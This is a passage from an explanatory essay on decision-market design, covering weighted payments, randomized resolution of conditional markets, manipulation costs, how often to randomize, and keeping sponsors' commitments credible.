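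Traders who can't cover their losses cause a different problem. Suppose someone with only $1,000 can bet on developer A without a full deposit. Moving the forecast to 100% would win $32,000 if the manager hires A and A finishes on time, and lose at most $1,000 otherwise. The trader would gain about $1,100 on average, compared with about $475 for honestly moving it to 70%. The sponsor has to require full deposits or use a score that is never negative, which costs more.

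Capping the multipliers brings back some of the bias. In the two-coin market with a 5% minimum, a cap of 10 raises the break-even price of B from 59 cents to 74 cents, and a cap of 5 raises it to 85 cents. A sponsor who can't afford to multiply payments by more than 10 should give every option at least a 10% chance instead of capping the multipliers.

The stated probabilities must also be the real ones. If the organizer announces a 5% chance for the lower-priced coin but traders think the true figure is 1%, they will pay about 88 cents for B. If they think the organizer will quietly redraw whenever the wrong coin comes up, they will again be sure of a refund. Chen and colleagues doubt that a project manager would keep a promise to hire the slower developer, and say deployment will probably require a more credible mechanism. A public draw run by somebody else would help if the sponsor is bound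 to accept the result.

Weights work only if they reflect everything that influenced the choice. Among the 1,000 firms in the first section, 20% of boards dismissed their chief executive. Multiplying every payment on dismissal by 5 would leave the price at 12 cents, because it would treat troubled and sound firms alike. But 80% of troubled firms dismissed and only 5% of sound ones did, so the right multipliers are 1.25 and 20. The weighted success rate is then

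(8 × 1.25 + 16 × 20) / (160 × 1.25 + 40 × 20) = 330/1,000,

which is the 33% that a lottery would have given. To use these multipliers, someone would have to know which firms were in trouble. When the sponsor draws lots with published probabilities, nobody needs that knowledge.

Weighting leaves two older problems unsolved. Someone who trades more than once might still mislead the others and correct them later. Chen and colleagues expect results about ordinary prediction markets to carry over, and under some conditions those markets do come to reflect everything traders know. Weighting also does nothing about forecasters who care which option is chosen. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) accepts that weighted payments restore honesty when the designer controls the reward, but it studies an agent whose reward comes from getting approval to act. The division head who gained $20,000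 from a product's development was in a similar position, and would still gain by overstating demand.

### Tickets that pay one over the probability

Many traders would rather buy tickets than submit probabilities and leave a deposit. Wang and Pfeiffer designed tickets that give the same average profit as weighted scores. A ticket on an option and an outcome pays 1/q dollars if the lot picks the option and the outcome follows. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the buyer gets no refund.

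If developer A has a 5% chance of getting the job and a 70% chance of then finishing on time, a ticket pays $20 with a probability of 3.5%, so it is worth 70 cents. Its price can be read as the conditional forecast. Each ticket is equivalent to 20 joint tickets that pay $1 if the manager hires A and A finishes on time. But buyers of joint tickets also have to guess the manager's probability of hiring A, while the payout of a weighted ticket adjusts to whatever that probability turns out to be. Weighted tickets tie up as little money as joint tickets do.

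Traders can't lose more than they paid, so the sponsor doesn't have to collect further debts from them. The risk moves to the sponsor instead. In an example from Wang and Pfeiffer, one trader moves the forecast for one option from 50% to 88% and the forecast for another from 50% to 27%. If the first option has a 5% chance in the draw and the second has 95%, the worst cases under a logarithmic score are:

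| Design | Trader's worst loss | Sponsor's worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | $28.70 | $11.30 |
| Weighted tickets | $2.05 | $37.95 |

The sponsor can't calculate its worst-case loss in advance, because the design doesn't limit how many tickets a trader can buy. For $1, a trader can buy one ticket on each possible outcome of the unlikely option. Together, these tickets pay $20 if the lot picks that option. This is a fair bet, but it leaves the forecast unchanged and adds no information.

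The sponsor could reverse the trades and buy tickets from the forecasters. In the same example, the sponsor would then pay at most 95 cents, but the trader could owe about $39. Wang and Pfeiffer also suggest having outside insurers take over the lottery part of the risk, probably for a small fee. The sponsor could then use lower minimum probabilities and still have a predictable worst case. When they wrote in 2021, no experiment had compared tickets and scores in decision markets, although one laboratory study of ordinary prediction markets had found that they performed similarly.

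### Repeated choices with unknown probabilities

A sponsor may not know the probabilities, for instance when the doctors at a clinic follow the forecasts only loosely. If the same choice comes up many times, the sponsor can use the divergence score, the penalty Boeken and colleagues suggested for removing the reward for predictability. This method still requires that nothing else affects both the choice of treatment and the patient's recovery.

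The clinic calculates the following for each treatment, where f is the forecast, p̂ is the observed recovery rate and n is the number of patients who received it:

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The second term, the allowance for chance, is exactly right on average as long as each treatment has at least two patients. The clinic then averages the results, weighting each treatment by its number of patients. An individual penalty can be slightly negative by chance, and the expert then receives a small bonus.

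Boeken and colleagues compared the divergence score with weighted scores in simulations with 2 to 46 cases. They used a mix of random and forecast-driven choices, and replaced the unknown probabilities in the weighted scores with observed frequencies. The divergence score was right on average at every sample size. The weighted scores were biased in small samples, but less so as the samples grew. They leave open whether an unbiased version exists.

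The divergence score has two weaknesses that weighted payments don't. First, it counts each treatment in proportion to its number of patients, so the average penalty for an error on a rare treatment is again q × d², and experts gain little by studying it. Second, the proof of honesty assumes the expert knows the true success rates. Suppose an expert is sure the standard treatment cures 50% of patients but thinks the new one cures either 30% or 90%, with equal probability. The honest forecast for the new treatment is 60%. If the clinic gives the treatment with the higher forecast to 95% of patients, an honest expert expects a penalty of about 0.086, because the new treatment's true rate will be 30 points from the forecast either way. Reporting 49% would move most patients to the standard treatment and cut the expected penalty to about 0.005. An expert can therefore gain by steering the clinic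 away from the treatment they know least about.

A clinic that can guarantee some patients for each treatment can avoid both weaknesses. It should choose those patients at random, average the ordinary Brier penalty separately for each treatment, and add the averages. This is equivalent to weighting by observed frequencies, but the guarantee removes that method's bias, which comes entirely from samples in which some option never occurs. Every treatment counts equally however many patients receive it, so the expert gains nothing by changing how many patients receive each one. If only two patients receive the new treatment, though, its average will depend heavily on luck, and the expert bears that risk.

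## Settling a random few questions and cancelling the rest

Importance weighting requires a sponsor to use a lottery for every decision and publish the real odds each time. With randomized resolution, the sponsor uses a lottery for only a few questions and can decide the rest freely.

1. The sponsor opens conditional markets on many questions. It announces how many it will settle, and the odds it will give each option in those.
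2. Trading closes, and the sponsor records the prices.
3. A public lot picks the few questions that will settle.
4. In each of them, a second lot chooses the option. The sponsor carries it out, and bets on that option settle when the outcome is known.
5. The sponsor cancels every other bet, returns the stakes and decides the remaining questions however it likes, with the prices in hand.

In the example of the 1,000 firms, the dismissal ticket cost 12 cents because troubled firms were more likely to dismiss. Suppose instead that bets settle only at firms picked at random, where a coin flip decides whether the firm dismisses its chief executive. The dismissal ticket will then cost 33 cents, which is the causal probability, and the ticket for keeping the chief executive will cost 25 cents. Directors don't have to disclose anything, and those at the other firms can combine the two prices with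 what they privately know.

### A weight of zero

Settling only the randomly decided questions is a form of importance weighting that gives zero weight to every decision the sponsor makes freely. Suppose a coin flip decides 5% of questions and the sponsor takes the favorite in the rest. Overall, the favorite has a 97.5% chance of being taken and the other option has a 2.5% chance.

| How the option came to be taken | Multiplier, ordinary weighting | Multiplier, randomized resolution |
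|---|---|---|
| Favorite, by free choice | 1.03 | 0 |
| Favorite, by lot | 1.03 | 40 |
| Other option, by lot | 40 | 40 |

In both columns each option's multiplier averages 1, so the probabilities cancel as in the previous section. But the multiplier of 1.03 is correct only if the sponsor always takes the favorite when it has a free choice. If the sponsor sometimes follows a confidential report instead, nobody outside can work out the correct figure. The multiplier of 40 is correct whatever the sponsor does, because it depends only on the lot.

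The drawback of that freedom is that 95% of the results earn forecasters nothing, and payments on the favorite become as risky as payments on the other option. Since both options have the same multiplier, the sponsor could leave it out without introducing bias, but the reward for accuracy would be 40 times smaller.

### From two dice to one chance in a thousand

Hanson described the idea in a 2006 article quoted on Overcoming Bias. Somebody rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to decide whether to change a policy. The useful prices are those conditional on a double one and a given coin result. Each of the two combinations has a 1 in 72 chance.

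Hanson (1999), in *Decision Markets*, had already suggested audits to lower the average cost of judging bets, presumably by judging only a random sample. That would save money but leave the selection bias in place, because the random draw would affect only which choices are judged.

A reader of Overcoming Bias asked whether Hanson's plan to reject 5% of acceptable changes at random would require bets to be conditional on the random draw. It would. Suppose a futarchy considers 1,000 proposals, would accept 300 and randomly rejects 15 of those. If bets on rejection settle in all 715 rejections, the prices reflect all of those cases, and only about 2% of them are random.

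In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), Dynomight proposed rolling a 20-sided die to determine whether bets count. If it lands on 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the organizer decides freely. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and the decision is made by coin flip. Dynomight also suggested that a rich funder collect proposals for a hundred expensive randomized trials and subsidize a market on each trial's result. The funder would pay for a random 5% of the trials, refund the bets on the other 95%, and use the market prices to choose another 10% to fund. This needs no coin flip because every bet is about what happens if a trial goes ahead.

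A third scheme in the same post uses ordinary importance weighting. A blogger reads a banned commenter's appeal whenever the market gives it more than a 25% chance of success. Otherwise, the blogger reads it one time in ten, with the bets ten times larger.

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* (Samin, 2025) cut the chance of settlement to 0.1% and added a thousandfold increase in the subsidy, so that traders would still find the research worthwhile. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which bases choices on conditional rather than causal probabilities.)

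### The money for 1,000 questions

Suppose a research funder has 1,000 project proposals and will fund one at random. A ticket on each project costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the project succeeds. A trader who spends an hour on each proposal, at a cost of $50 an hour, can find a 10-cent mispricing in every market.

| | All 1,000 settle | One settles, same stakes | One settles, stakes 1,000 times larger |
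|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets bought per question | 500 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Cost of research | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Average trading profit | $50,000 | $50 | $50,000 |
| Money tied up, separate stakes | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250 million |
| Money tied up, one shared stake | Not possible | $250 | $250,000 |

A single stake can back the trades on all 1,000 questions, as it did for the board's 50 candidates. *Quantum Markets* (Yukseloglu and Larbi, 2025) uses the same accounting for proposals to change the Ethereum blockchain. There are more than 700 proposals, so a trader who split $1 million evenly among them would have less than $1,500 for each. Under the paper's design, the trader can use the full $1 million on every one. However, the proposal with the highest price is the one that settles, so the incentive to steer remains. In the paper's example, a trader raises one proposal's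 forecast from $100 to about $3,000 but earns nothing, because another proposal stands at $3,500. If the proposal to settle were drawn at random, the trader would have some chance of earning money from that correction.

Sharing stakes does not reduce the cost of research, which is $50,000 however many questions settle. At ordinary stakes, the trader would spend $50,000 to earn $50. Raising the stakes a thousandfold restores the profit. On average it costs the sponsor no more, because a $5 million Brier prize on the one question that settles costs the same as a $5,000 prize on each of 1,000 questions.

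Settling only one question makes the trader's profit much riskier. When all 1,000 questions settle, good and bad luck largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the profit is about $7,700 if the projects are independent. When one settles, the trader has a 60% chance of winning $250,000 and a 40% chance of losing it. One reader of Samin's post expected traders to demand much more than a thousandfold increase for this reason. Someone replied that a firm trading in millions of markets would still see thousands settle, but most sponsors can't count on such firms. Drawing ten questions and raising stakes a hundredfold would cut the standard deviation from $245,000 to about $77,000 with the same money tied up, but the funder would have to pay for ten random projects.

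Sharing also favors generalists. A specialist who understands one proposal needs the same $250,000 stake to earn $50 on average. At 4% a year, interest on the stake is about $27 a day, so a two-day wait for the draw would use up the profit.

### Insurance and lottery-backed stakes

Samin suggests insurance for a sponsor who has only one question and so can't spread the cost over several. To give traders the equivalent of a $10,000 subsidy, the sponsor promises $10 million if the random draw selects the question, and pays an insurer about $10,010 to cover the promise. Readers objected that a $10 margin was far too little for tying up so much money. The reply was that an insurer with a million clients could pay most claims out of premiums.

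Pooling works, though $10 is optimistic. With a million independent draws, the insurer can expect 1,000 payouts, and the standard deviation is 32 payouts, or about $316 million. Holding three times that amount in reserve, at 5% a year, costs $47 per client. With only 1,000 clients, the insurer expects one payout but should be able to cover five. The extra $40 million in reserve costs $2,000 per client, a fifth of the premium. If a single draw picks exactly one of the 1,000 clients, the insurer knows that it will pay $10 million and needs no reserve. Samin also discusses this version, with the sponsors pooling their questions without an insurer.

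Traders could use something similar. A commenter on Rasmont's post proposed selling claims that pay $1 only if the lot picks a particular question. At a 0.1% chance, a fair price is a tenth of a cent, so the specialist could buy 250,000 of these claims for $250 and use them as the stake. The claims pay for the tickets if the lot picks the specialist's question; otherwise they expire and the $250 is lost. The average profit is still $50, but a year's interest falls from $10,000 to $10.

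Rasmont first understood the proposal as letting people trade without any money and billing them if the lot picked their question. Traders who couldn't pay would default, so their bets would mean little. Lottery-backed claims avoid this as long as the seller can pay. Nobody has inside information about a fair lot, so the seller also avoids a common problem in insurance, where buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does.

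In effect, these claims turn a called-off bet into the joint ticket from the second section, except that the sponsor publishes the chance of the condition.

### A contractor with deep pockets

Rasmont's main objection is that rare settlement makes it cheap to buy a decision. Suppose a government must choose between two contractors, Pork, Inc. and a better but poorer rival. It settles the market 1% of the time, by coin flip. Otherwise it cancels the bets and gives the contract to whichever firm has the higher price 80% of the time. If B is what the contract is worth to Pork and L is the money Pork spends on pushing up its own price, Rasmont puts Pork's average gain at

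0.99 × 0.80 × B − 0.01 × L/2.

Pork gets the contract 79.2% of the time and loses its stake 0.5% of the time. It comes out ahead as long as L is less than 158 times B, a figure Rasmont rounds to 160.

The formula overstates how much Pork gains from manipulation. A government that picks the higher price 80% of the time picks the lower one 20% of the time, so Pork would have had some chance of winning the contract anyway. Its expected gain from manipulation is 0.99 × (0.80 − 0.20), or 59.4% of B, which lowers the limit to 119 times B. B should also be Pork's profit on the contract. If that profit is 10% of the contract's price, the limit is only 12 times the price.

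Dropping the assumption that Pork loses its whole stake has the opposite effect. If Pork pays 60 cents for tickets worth 40, it loses a third of its stake on average when they settle, so it could stake 356 times its profit. The stake's size is therefore a poor measure of the danger. The average loss Pork can afford is a better one, and it is 59.4% of Pork's profit however large the stake.

That loss is income for anyone who sells Pork the overpriced tickets. Rasmont argues that nobody will want it, because opponents have to match Pork's capital and get paid only 0.5% of the time. This is a good argument when the stakes are cash. An opponent who sells at 60 cents puts up 40 cents and expects to gain 0.1 cents, but a month's interest costs 0.13 cents. Pork pays interest too, but it has a contract to cover it. With lottery-backed claims, the opponent's stake costs only 0.2 cents, with negligible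 interest. In the discussion, Rasmont agreed that removing the cost of locked-up money would make it profitable to correct much smaller errors.

Opponents can also use the scaled-up subsidy. Suppose the contract would bring Pork $1 million in profit, and the sponsor multiplies a $100,000 Brier prize by 200 because each option settles 1 time in 200. Each time Pork pushes its price from 40 to 60 cents, it loses $4,000 on average, and whoever pushes it back gains $4,000. Pork could afford to do this 148 times. But if nobody responded, a single push would raise its chance of the $1 million by 59 percentage points. Scaling only restores the cost of manipulation to what it would be in a market that always settles. Protection still depends on other traders pushing back, and Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold suggests they often respond slowly.

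A reader of Samin's post worried that such a rare punishment would deter people less than its average size suggests. But if everyone uses lottery-backed claims, Pork pays part of the cost up front every time. Settlement also becomes more likely when a trader repeats the bet. *Futarchy Fix* describes a rich trader who bets that a policy will turn out badly so that nobody tries it, gets a refund, and then does the same to the next policy. If each bet has a 0.5% chance of being settled, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 100 will be.

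Hanson's slides on conditional markets present a model of the same problem. If traders know how strongly a group wants to bias a price, the group's trades have no effect, because everyone else allows for them. A hidden motive can make prices less accurate, though it also attracts speculators. Hanson therefore recommends making a group's net trades visible rather than banning it from the market. In this example, everyone knows that Pork wants the contract. But the model's uninformed traders always move the price to what they think the ticket is worth, and real traders will do that only if holding the bets costs little.

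### Whether using the prices spoils them

Rasmont also makes a more basic claim, that if decision makers use the prices in any regular way, traders will account for it and the prices will become conditional estimates again.

Suppose that in the two-coin example the organizer reveals coin B before the close, then 1% of the time flips a coin chosen at random and settles the market, and otherwise flips the higher-priced coin and refunds everyone. A ticket on B stands 0.5% of the time whether B is all heads or all tails, so its fair price is 59 cents, as it was with weighted payments. The organizer's choice the other 99% of the time doesn't affect the price, because all tickets are refunded. Approving the bronze bull by random draw likewise leaves good and bad times equally likely, so the two prices differ by the bull's true effect of −0.1.

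So the claim is wrong about traders who care only about their bets. Pork's overpriced tickets aren't evidence for it either, because Pork buys them to win the contract and expects to lose money on them.

The sponsor's use of prices can still affect the outcome if other people act on what they expect the sponsor to choose. Suppose the prices favor a tram line, and engineering firms start hiring for it. If the random draw then picks buses, the bus project may go worse than it would have if the firms had had time to prepare. The price of the bus ticket correctly forecasts how buses would do if they were chosen unexpectedly, but the city wants to know how they would do if everyone expected the choice.

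A commenter on Samin's post used Newcomb's problem as an extreme case. A player can take one closed box or that box plus $1,000, and the closed box contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000. Suppose the predictor can foresee the player's free choices but not how the lot will fall. The commenter found only one stable result, in which both markets give a zero chance of the million, the player takes both the box and the $1,000, and the closed box is empty even when the lot makes the player leave the $1,000. Those prices are accurate, but they don't show that a player known for leaving the $1,000 would have been much richer.

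A deliberate choice may also have effects that a random one lacks. A board that deliberately dismisses its chief executive may alarm the company's lenders, who would learn nothing from a random dismissal. If their alarm affects the outcome being forecast, the price will not reflect that effect.

### Running the draw

The sponsor should fix the options, their odds and the method of drawing before trading starts. For example, it could publish a formula that converts the next national lottery numbers into a list of questions and choices. The odds don't have to be equal. The sponsor can give a terrible-looking option a small chance, as long as prices don't influence that chance, but the option then needs larger stakes to attract the same amount of research. A participant in the discussion of Samin's post noted that whoever writes the list can cheat by splitting a favorite option in two. If the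 list had two options with equal odds, this would raise the favorite's chance from 50% to 67%. An independent body could set the odds instead.

Nobody should learn the result of the draw before trading closes. A trader who knew which of the 1,000 proposals would settle could expect to make $50,000 from a 10-cent mispricing on it, instead of $50. Traders could also push the price of a question they knew would be cancelled to any level without risking money, and the sponsor would then act on that price. The draw should be held as soon as trading closes, to reduce the risk of a leak and return most of the stakes quickly.

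The hardest requirement is to carry out whatever the lot picks. Suppose traders expect the organizer of the two-coin market to back out half the time if the lot picks coin B and B is all tails. By the earlier formula, B's price rises from 59 to 74 cents, even though the lot decides only 1% of cases. Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) wrote that Hanson's remedies for selection bias in terrorism futures (proposed bets on attacks) sounded politically difficult to implement. Even Dynomight, who recommends the method for research funding, hoped that NATO would not use it to decide on a no-fly zone over Ukraine.

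## Deciding which options to try at random, and how often

Weighted payments and randomized resolution both require the sponsor to occasionally take an option that looks worse. Doing so less often means fewer bad choices but larger payments when an unlikely option is drawn at random.

### What a coin flip costs

Suppose a company is choosing between two suppliers, and one would earn it $100,000 more than the other. The company flips a coin in 5% of its decisions and follows the forecasts in the rest. If the forecasts always favor the better supplier, the company picks the worse one 2.5% of the time. The expected cost of the coin flips is 0.025 × $100,000, or $2,500 a decision.

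Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, and then the coin may correct them. If the forecasts favor the better supplier with probability b, and a coin flip replaces them with probability ε, the expected cost is

ε × (b − ½) × $100,000.

With a 5% chance of a coin flip, this is $1,500 if the forecasts are right 80% of the time and $0 if they are no better than random guessing.

The benefit of a lottery depends on how well the company would choose without one. Suppose hidden information and steering would leave it with the better supplier only 70% of the time, while honest forecasts are right 80% of the time. The extra ten points are worth $10,000 a decision, so the company gains $8,500 after the cost of the coin flips and before paying the forecasters. Few sponsors know either percentage, but they may only need to judge whether the coin flips would improve the forecasts by more than 1.5 points,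 which is enough to cover the cost of the flips at 80% accuracy.

### How small the chance can be

A 1% coin flip would cost only a fifth as much, but the sponsor would have to promise larger payments. Let m be the worse option's chance of being taken, D the gap between the options, and W the most that the sponsor could owe on that option before weighting. The sponsor must keep W/m in reserve until the draw. If i is the annual interest rate and T is the length of the wait in years, the total cost is

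mD + iTW/m,

which is lowest when m = √(iTW/D).

With a $10,000 Brier score and an opening forecast of 50%, W is $2,500. The table assumes a month of trading and 4% interest.

| Chance of taking the worse option | Expected cost of bad choices | Reserve | Interest on the reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 | $2.5 million | $8,333 | $8,433 |
| 0.9% | $900 | $278,000 | $926 | $1,826 |
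| 2.5% | $2,500 | $100,000 | $333 | $2,833 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $25,000 | $83 | $10,083 |

The best chance here is about 0.9%, which means flipping a coin in 1.8% of decisions. If the sponsor had to hold the reserve for a year, the best chance would be 3.2%. Traders' deposits and risks also grow as the chance shrinks, so the sponsor should treat 0.9% as a minimum. If the gap between the options were four times as large, the best chance would be half as large.

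### When the same choice comes up again

A company that signs hundreds of similar contracts can also learn from the results themselves. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, calculate how much testing is worthwhile when a firm tries two versions of something on random groups of customers and then gives everyone else the version that did better. With N customers in total, the best number of trials for each version is

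n = √(Nr/4 + (3r/4)²) − 3r/4, where r = (s/σ)².

Here s is the standard deviation of the luck in a single result, and σ (sigma) measures how uncertain the firm is about each version's true average. When N is large, n grows roughly in proportion to the square root of N.

The next table applies the formula to suppliers that differ by $100,000 on average. Luck shifts a single result by about $177,000, so s is twice σ. The company starts with no reason to prefer either supplier.

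| Similar decisions ahead | Trials of each supplier | Share of decisions spent on trials | Average shortfall per decision from always choosing the better supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20% | $32,100 |
| 100 | 7 | 14% | $15,700 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 5.8% | $5,800 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 1.9% | $2,000 |

A 5% rate is therefore about right for a run of 1,000 decisions, but the company should do all its testing at the start. If it kept flipping a coin in 5% of decisions indefinitely, it would keep paying up to $2,500 a decision for information it already had.

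These trials are much smaller than a conventional significance test would require. For a website expecting 100,000 visitors, Feit and Berman recommend showing each of two pages to 2,284 people. The firm would then choose the worse page 10% of the time, but mostly when the pages were nearly equal. A standard test would need 18,468 people per page and would lose 476 clicks overall. A firm unsure of the right size should choose a larger test, because a test that is too large loses fewer clicks than one that is too small by the same amount.

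Bandit algorithms balance trying options against using the best one known so far. One of these, Thompson sampling, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results to date. In the website example, it gained 136 more clicks than the single test, out of almost 70,000. It combines easily with weighted payments because every option has a known chance of being chosen. But the chances of weaker options keep shrinking, so a sponsor who still needs forecasts for them should set a fixed minimum chance.

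This learning works only when the decisions are alike. If every question is new, as when a board considers a different candidate each time, past results can't replace forecasts, and the sponsor has to keep randomizing at a steady rate.

Keeping people honest may also increase the losses from exploration. In *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025), a forecaster picks one expert each round, sometimes seeing only that expert's report, and the expert earns $1 for being picked. Experts who plan ahead might misreport to be picked again. The paper's mechanism prevents this by separating the rounds used for learning about the experts from the rest. Its cumulative shortfall over T rounds grows with T^(2/3), compared with the √T possible without this separation. Ignoring constants, that is 100 rather than 32 over 1,000 rounds. The paper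 conjectures that no truthful mechanism can do better. The result may not carry over to decision markets, because the forecaster is choosing among experts and sees the outcome whichever one is picked.

### Traders that learn

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a decision market whose traders were learning algorithms. In each round, a decision maker chose between two urns, hoping to get a red one. Two-thirds of the balls in a red urn were red, compared with one-third in a blue urn. Each trader privately saw one ball from one of the urns, revised the previous trader's forecasts, and earned a weighted logarithmic score. The decision maker took the urn with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time.

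With 3, 5, 9 or 15 traders, the final forecasts came close to those of an ideal reasoner who had seen every ball, and were about as accurate as those of a single algorithm that saw all the balls. The single algorithm took longer to learn when there were more balls, but the market did not. The decision maker still found fewer red urns than the ideal reasoner would have, mainly because of the fixed 10% exploration rate.

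Wang and Pfeiffer then had the decision maker always take the favorite. A lone trader usually still learned to be honest, but in some runs it learned to understate one urn's chances after seeing a red ball from the other. With three traders, the first learned to overstate both urns' chances and took most of the reward. The other two corrected the forecasts, which ended up about as accurate as with the lottery, so in this set-up the lottery only made the rewards fairer.

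This is weak evidence that a sponsor can do without a lottery. The algorithms learned by making small adjustments, and Wang and Pfeiffer point out that this makes some lies hard for them to find, because a small lie reduces the trader's accuracy without changing the decision. A person who understood the rules could start with a lie large enough to change it.

Some recent work tries to avoid random choices altogether. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats randomizing as one of several interchangeable remedies, along with compensating experts for their stake in the decision, scoring them on proxy outcomes, and making them compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) develops the last remedy by scoring forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss and they can't all benefit from steering the decision. Its basic model assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities,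 which removes much of the reason for asking several.

### Rejecting 5% of accepted changes

Hanson's plan would randomly reject about 5% of acceptable changes but never randomly adopt unacceptable ones. He argues on Overcoming Bias that occasionally skipping a planned change does much less harm than making one that nobody wanted.

In the earlier example, a futarchy would accept 300 of 1,000 proposals and randomly reject 15 of those. If each accepted proposal is worth $100,000, the rejections cost $1.5 million. Flipping a coin for 5% of all 1,000 proposals would block 7.5 good changes and adopt 17.5 bad ones on average. If each bad change loses $100,000, the coin flips cost $2.5 million in total. If each loses $1 million, they cost $18.25 million.

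Random rejection provides information about what happens without the change. In the example of the 1,000 firms, 200 boards dismissed their chief executives. Suppose a lottery stops 5% of those dismissals, and the ten affected firms are typical of the 200.

| | Firms | Share that beat $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Board dismisses | 190 | 12% |
| Lottery stops the dismissal | 10 | 10% |
| Board chooses to keep | 800 | 29% |

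If bets on keeping the chief executive settle at all 810 firms that keep theirs, the ticket costs 28.5 cents, almost the same as before, and dismissal still looks harmful. If they settle only at the ten firms picked at random, the ticket costs 10 cents, less than the 12-cent dismissal ticket, so the prices correctly show that dismissal helps. But the bets would then settle at only 1% of firms, so the sponsor would have to raise the stakes.

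The 2-point difference applies only to firms whose boards wanted a dismissal, most of which were in trouble. Choosing dismissals by lottery across all firms would show an 8-point benefit. To learn about the sound firms that kept their chief executives, somebody would have to order a few dismissals at random.

The method also corrects the error in the bronze bull example. If the lottery can reject the bull only when the market would have approved it, both tickets reflect the same state of the economy, so their prices differ by the bull's true effect of −0.1. The method helps little with a good proposal that everyone expects the market to reject, because traders then expect a refund on both tickets.

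Rasmont objects that "change" and "no change" are only labels, since refusing a stimulus package in a slump is itself a bold policy of letting firms fail. The labels matter under Hanson's rule because the lottery can block only a change. Someone who opposes a tax break could propose abolishing it and face a 5% risk of random rejection. If the tax break had an expiry date, renewing it would be the change, and its supporters would face that risk instead. An independent body could reduce such gaming by defining the default before anyone drafts a proposal. The rules also have to restrict resubmission, because a second attempt would cut the risk of random rejection from 5% to 0.25%.

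Adopting proposals at random would create a different problem, because people could gain by submitting proposals that everyone else opposed. If each proposal had a 2.5% chance of adoption, someone who asked for $1 million could expect an average of $25,000. The reviewers recommended in *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* would have to screen out such requests.

### Why nobody believes the manager

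Chen and colleagues doubted that a project manager would keep a promise to follow a random draw when choosing a developer. By the time of the draw, the manager already has the forecasts and gains nothing more by hiring the developer predicted to be slower. If the difference between the developers is worth $100,000 and the forecasts are right 80% of the time, ignoring a draw that picks the developer predicted to be slower gains the manager $60,000 on average.

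Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, describe when randomizing is worthwhile. Someone who only maximizes expected value never strictly prefers choosing at random to choosing the best option. Randomizing becomes the best choice when the experimenter has a large sample and cares enough about convincing a skeptical audience. They give the example of the head of a privately held firm who is considering a new production technology and has neither a large sample nor a skeptical audience. A manager hiring one developer is in much the same position, except that the traders are a skeptical audience until they have made their forecasts.

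A manager who expects to need forecasts again has a reason to keep the promise. In the supplier example, honest forecasts were worth a net $8,500 per decision. If traders would never trust the company again after one broken promise, the company should follow the random draw if it expects to make at least eight more such decisions. This works only if traders can see both the draw and the choice that follows. For a one-off decision, the manager could post a bond worth more than the gain from cheating, or let someone else run the draw and sign the contract.

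Governments can write random assignment into law. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, propose self-executing experiments, in which a statute specifies in advance how the results will change the law. Rival parties might both vote for such an experiment because each expects the results to support its side. Medicare's prescription drug program provides some precedent for large-scale random assignment. It randomly assigned more than six million people to insurance plans, although they were free to switch.

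Officials who randomize without clear authority can lose their jobs. A judicial commission in New York removed a judge in 1982 for flipping a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day sentence, and Virginia's Supreme Court removed another judge for settling a Christmas custody dispute by coin flip. Abramowicz and colleagues defend randomizing as a way to learn, but concede that a coin flip in a single case is unlikely to teach much.

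A head office that can't order its branches to experiment may still be able to persuade them. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) studies a planner who can influence self-interested decision makers only by controlling what they learn about earlier results. Suppose method A is equally likely to be worth $200,000 or nothing, while method B has a one-in-five chance of being worth $400,000 and is otherwise worthless, for an average of $80,000. The first branch tries A and reports the result only to head office. If A fails, head office recommends B to the next branch. If A succeeds, head office can still recommend B up to two-thirds of the time, and the branch will follow the advice because it doesn't know whether A failed. But if everyone knew that A was worth exactly $100,000, no recommendation could persuade a branch to try B.

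### Options too harmful to try whole

Some options are too dangerous to choose at random. If an option would do $1 billion of damage and the sponsor will accept an expected loss of $2,500 a decision, the chance of drawing it can't exceed 1 in 400,000. A $1,000 payment would then become $400 million. Traders also wouldn't believe the sponsor would carry out such an option if it were drawn. The sponsor should exclude these options from the draw and say so before trading starts. Abramowicz and colleagues would also exclude options whose effects are already clear, such as using a parachute.

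Often the sponsor can try an option on a small scale instead. Suppose a national policy would lose $100 million if it failed. Giving it a 2% chance of adoption would then cost $2 million on average. Trying it in 2 of 100 similar districts, chosen by lot, would cost the same on average but couldn't lose more than $2 million. The pilot also always produces a result, so the sponsor doesn't have to multiply payments by 50 to make up for a 2% chance of getting one.

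Abramowicz and colleagues recommend randomizing over the smallest units that barely affect each other. Giving drivers on the same road different speed limits could cause accidents, so it makes more sense to randomize by town. But the sample size is then the number of towns, however many people drive in them. Companies also affect each other. If a costly rule applies to only some firms, their competitors gain business, and comparing the two groups will exaggerate the harm the rule would do if it applied to everyone.

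If the sponsor intends to adopt a policy everywhere, it can randomize the starting dates. Forecasters could bet on accident rates from January to June in towns that start in January and in towns that start in July. This requires only a six-month delay in some places. However, the comparison won't show effects that take longer than six months to appear, and it will be misleading if the later towns start preparing early.

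A pilot also changes the condition being forecast. A policy that works in two districts may fail nationally because there aren't enough trained staff for every district. The sponsor can ask for forecasts of both the pilot and the national policy, but the pilot's results will settle only the bets on the pilot.

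## Getting forecasts when the condition cannot be brought about

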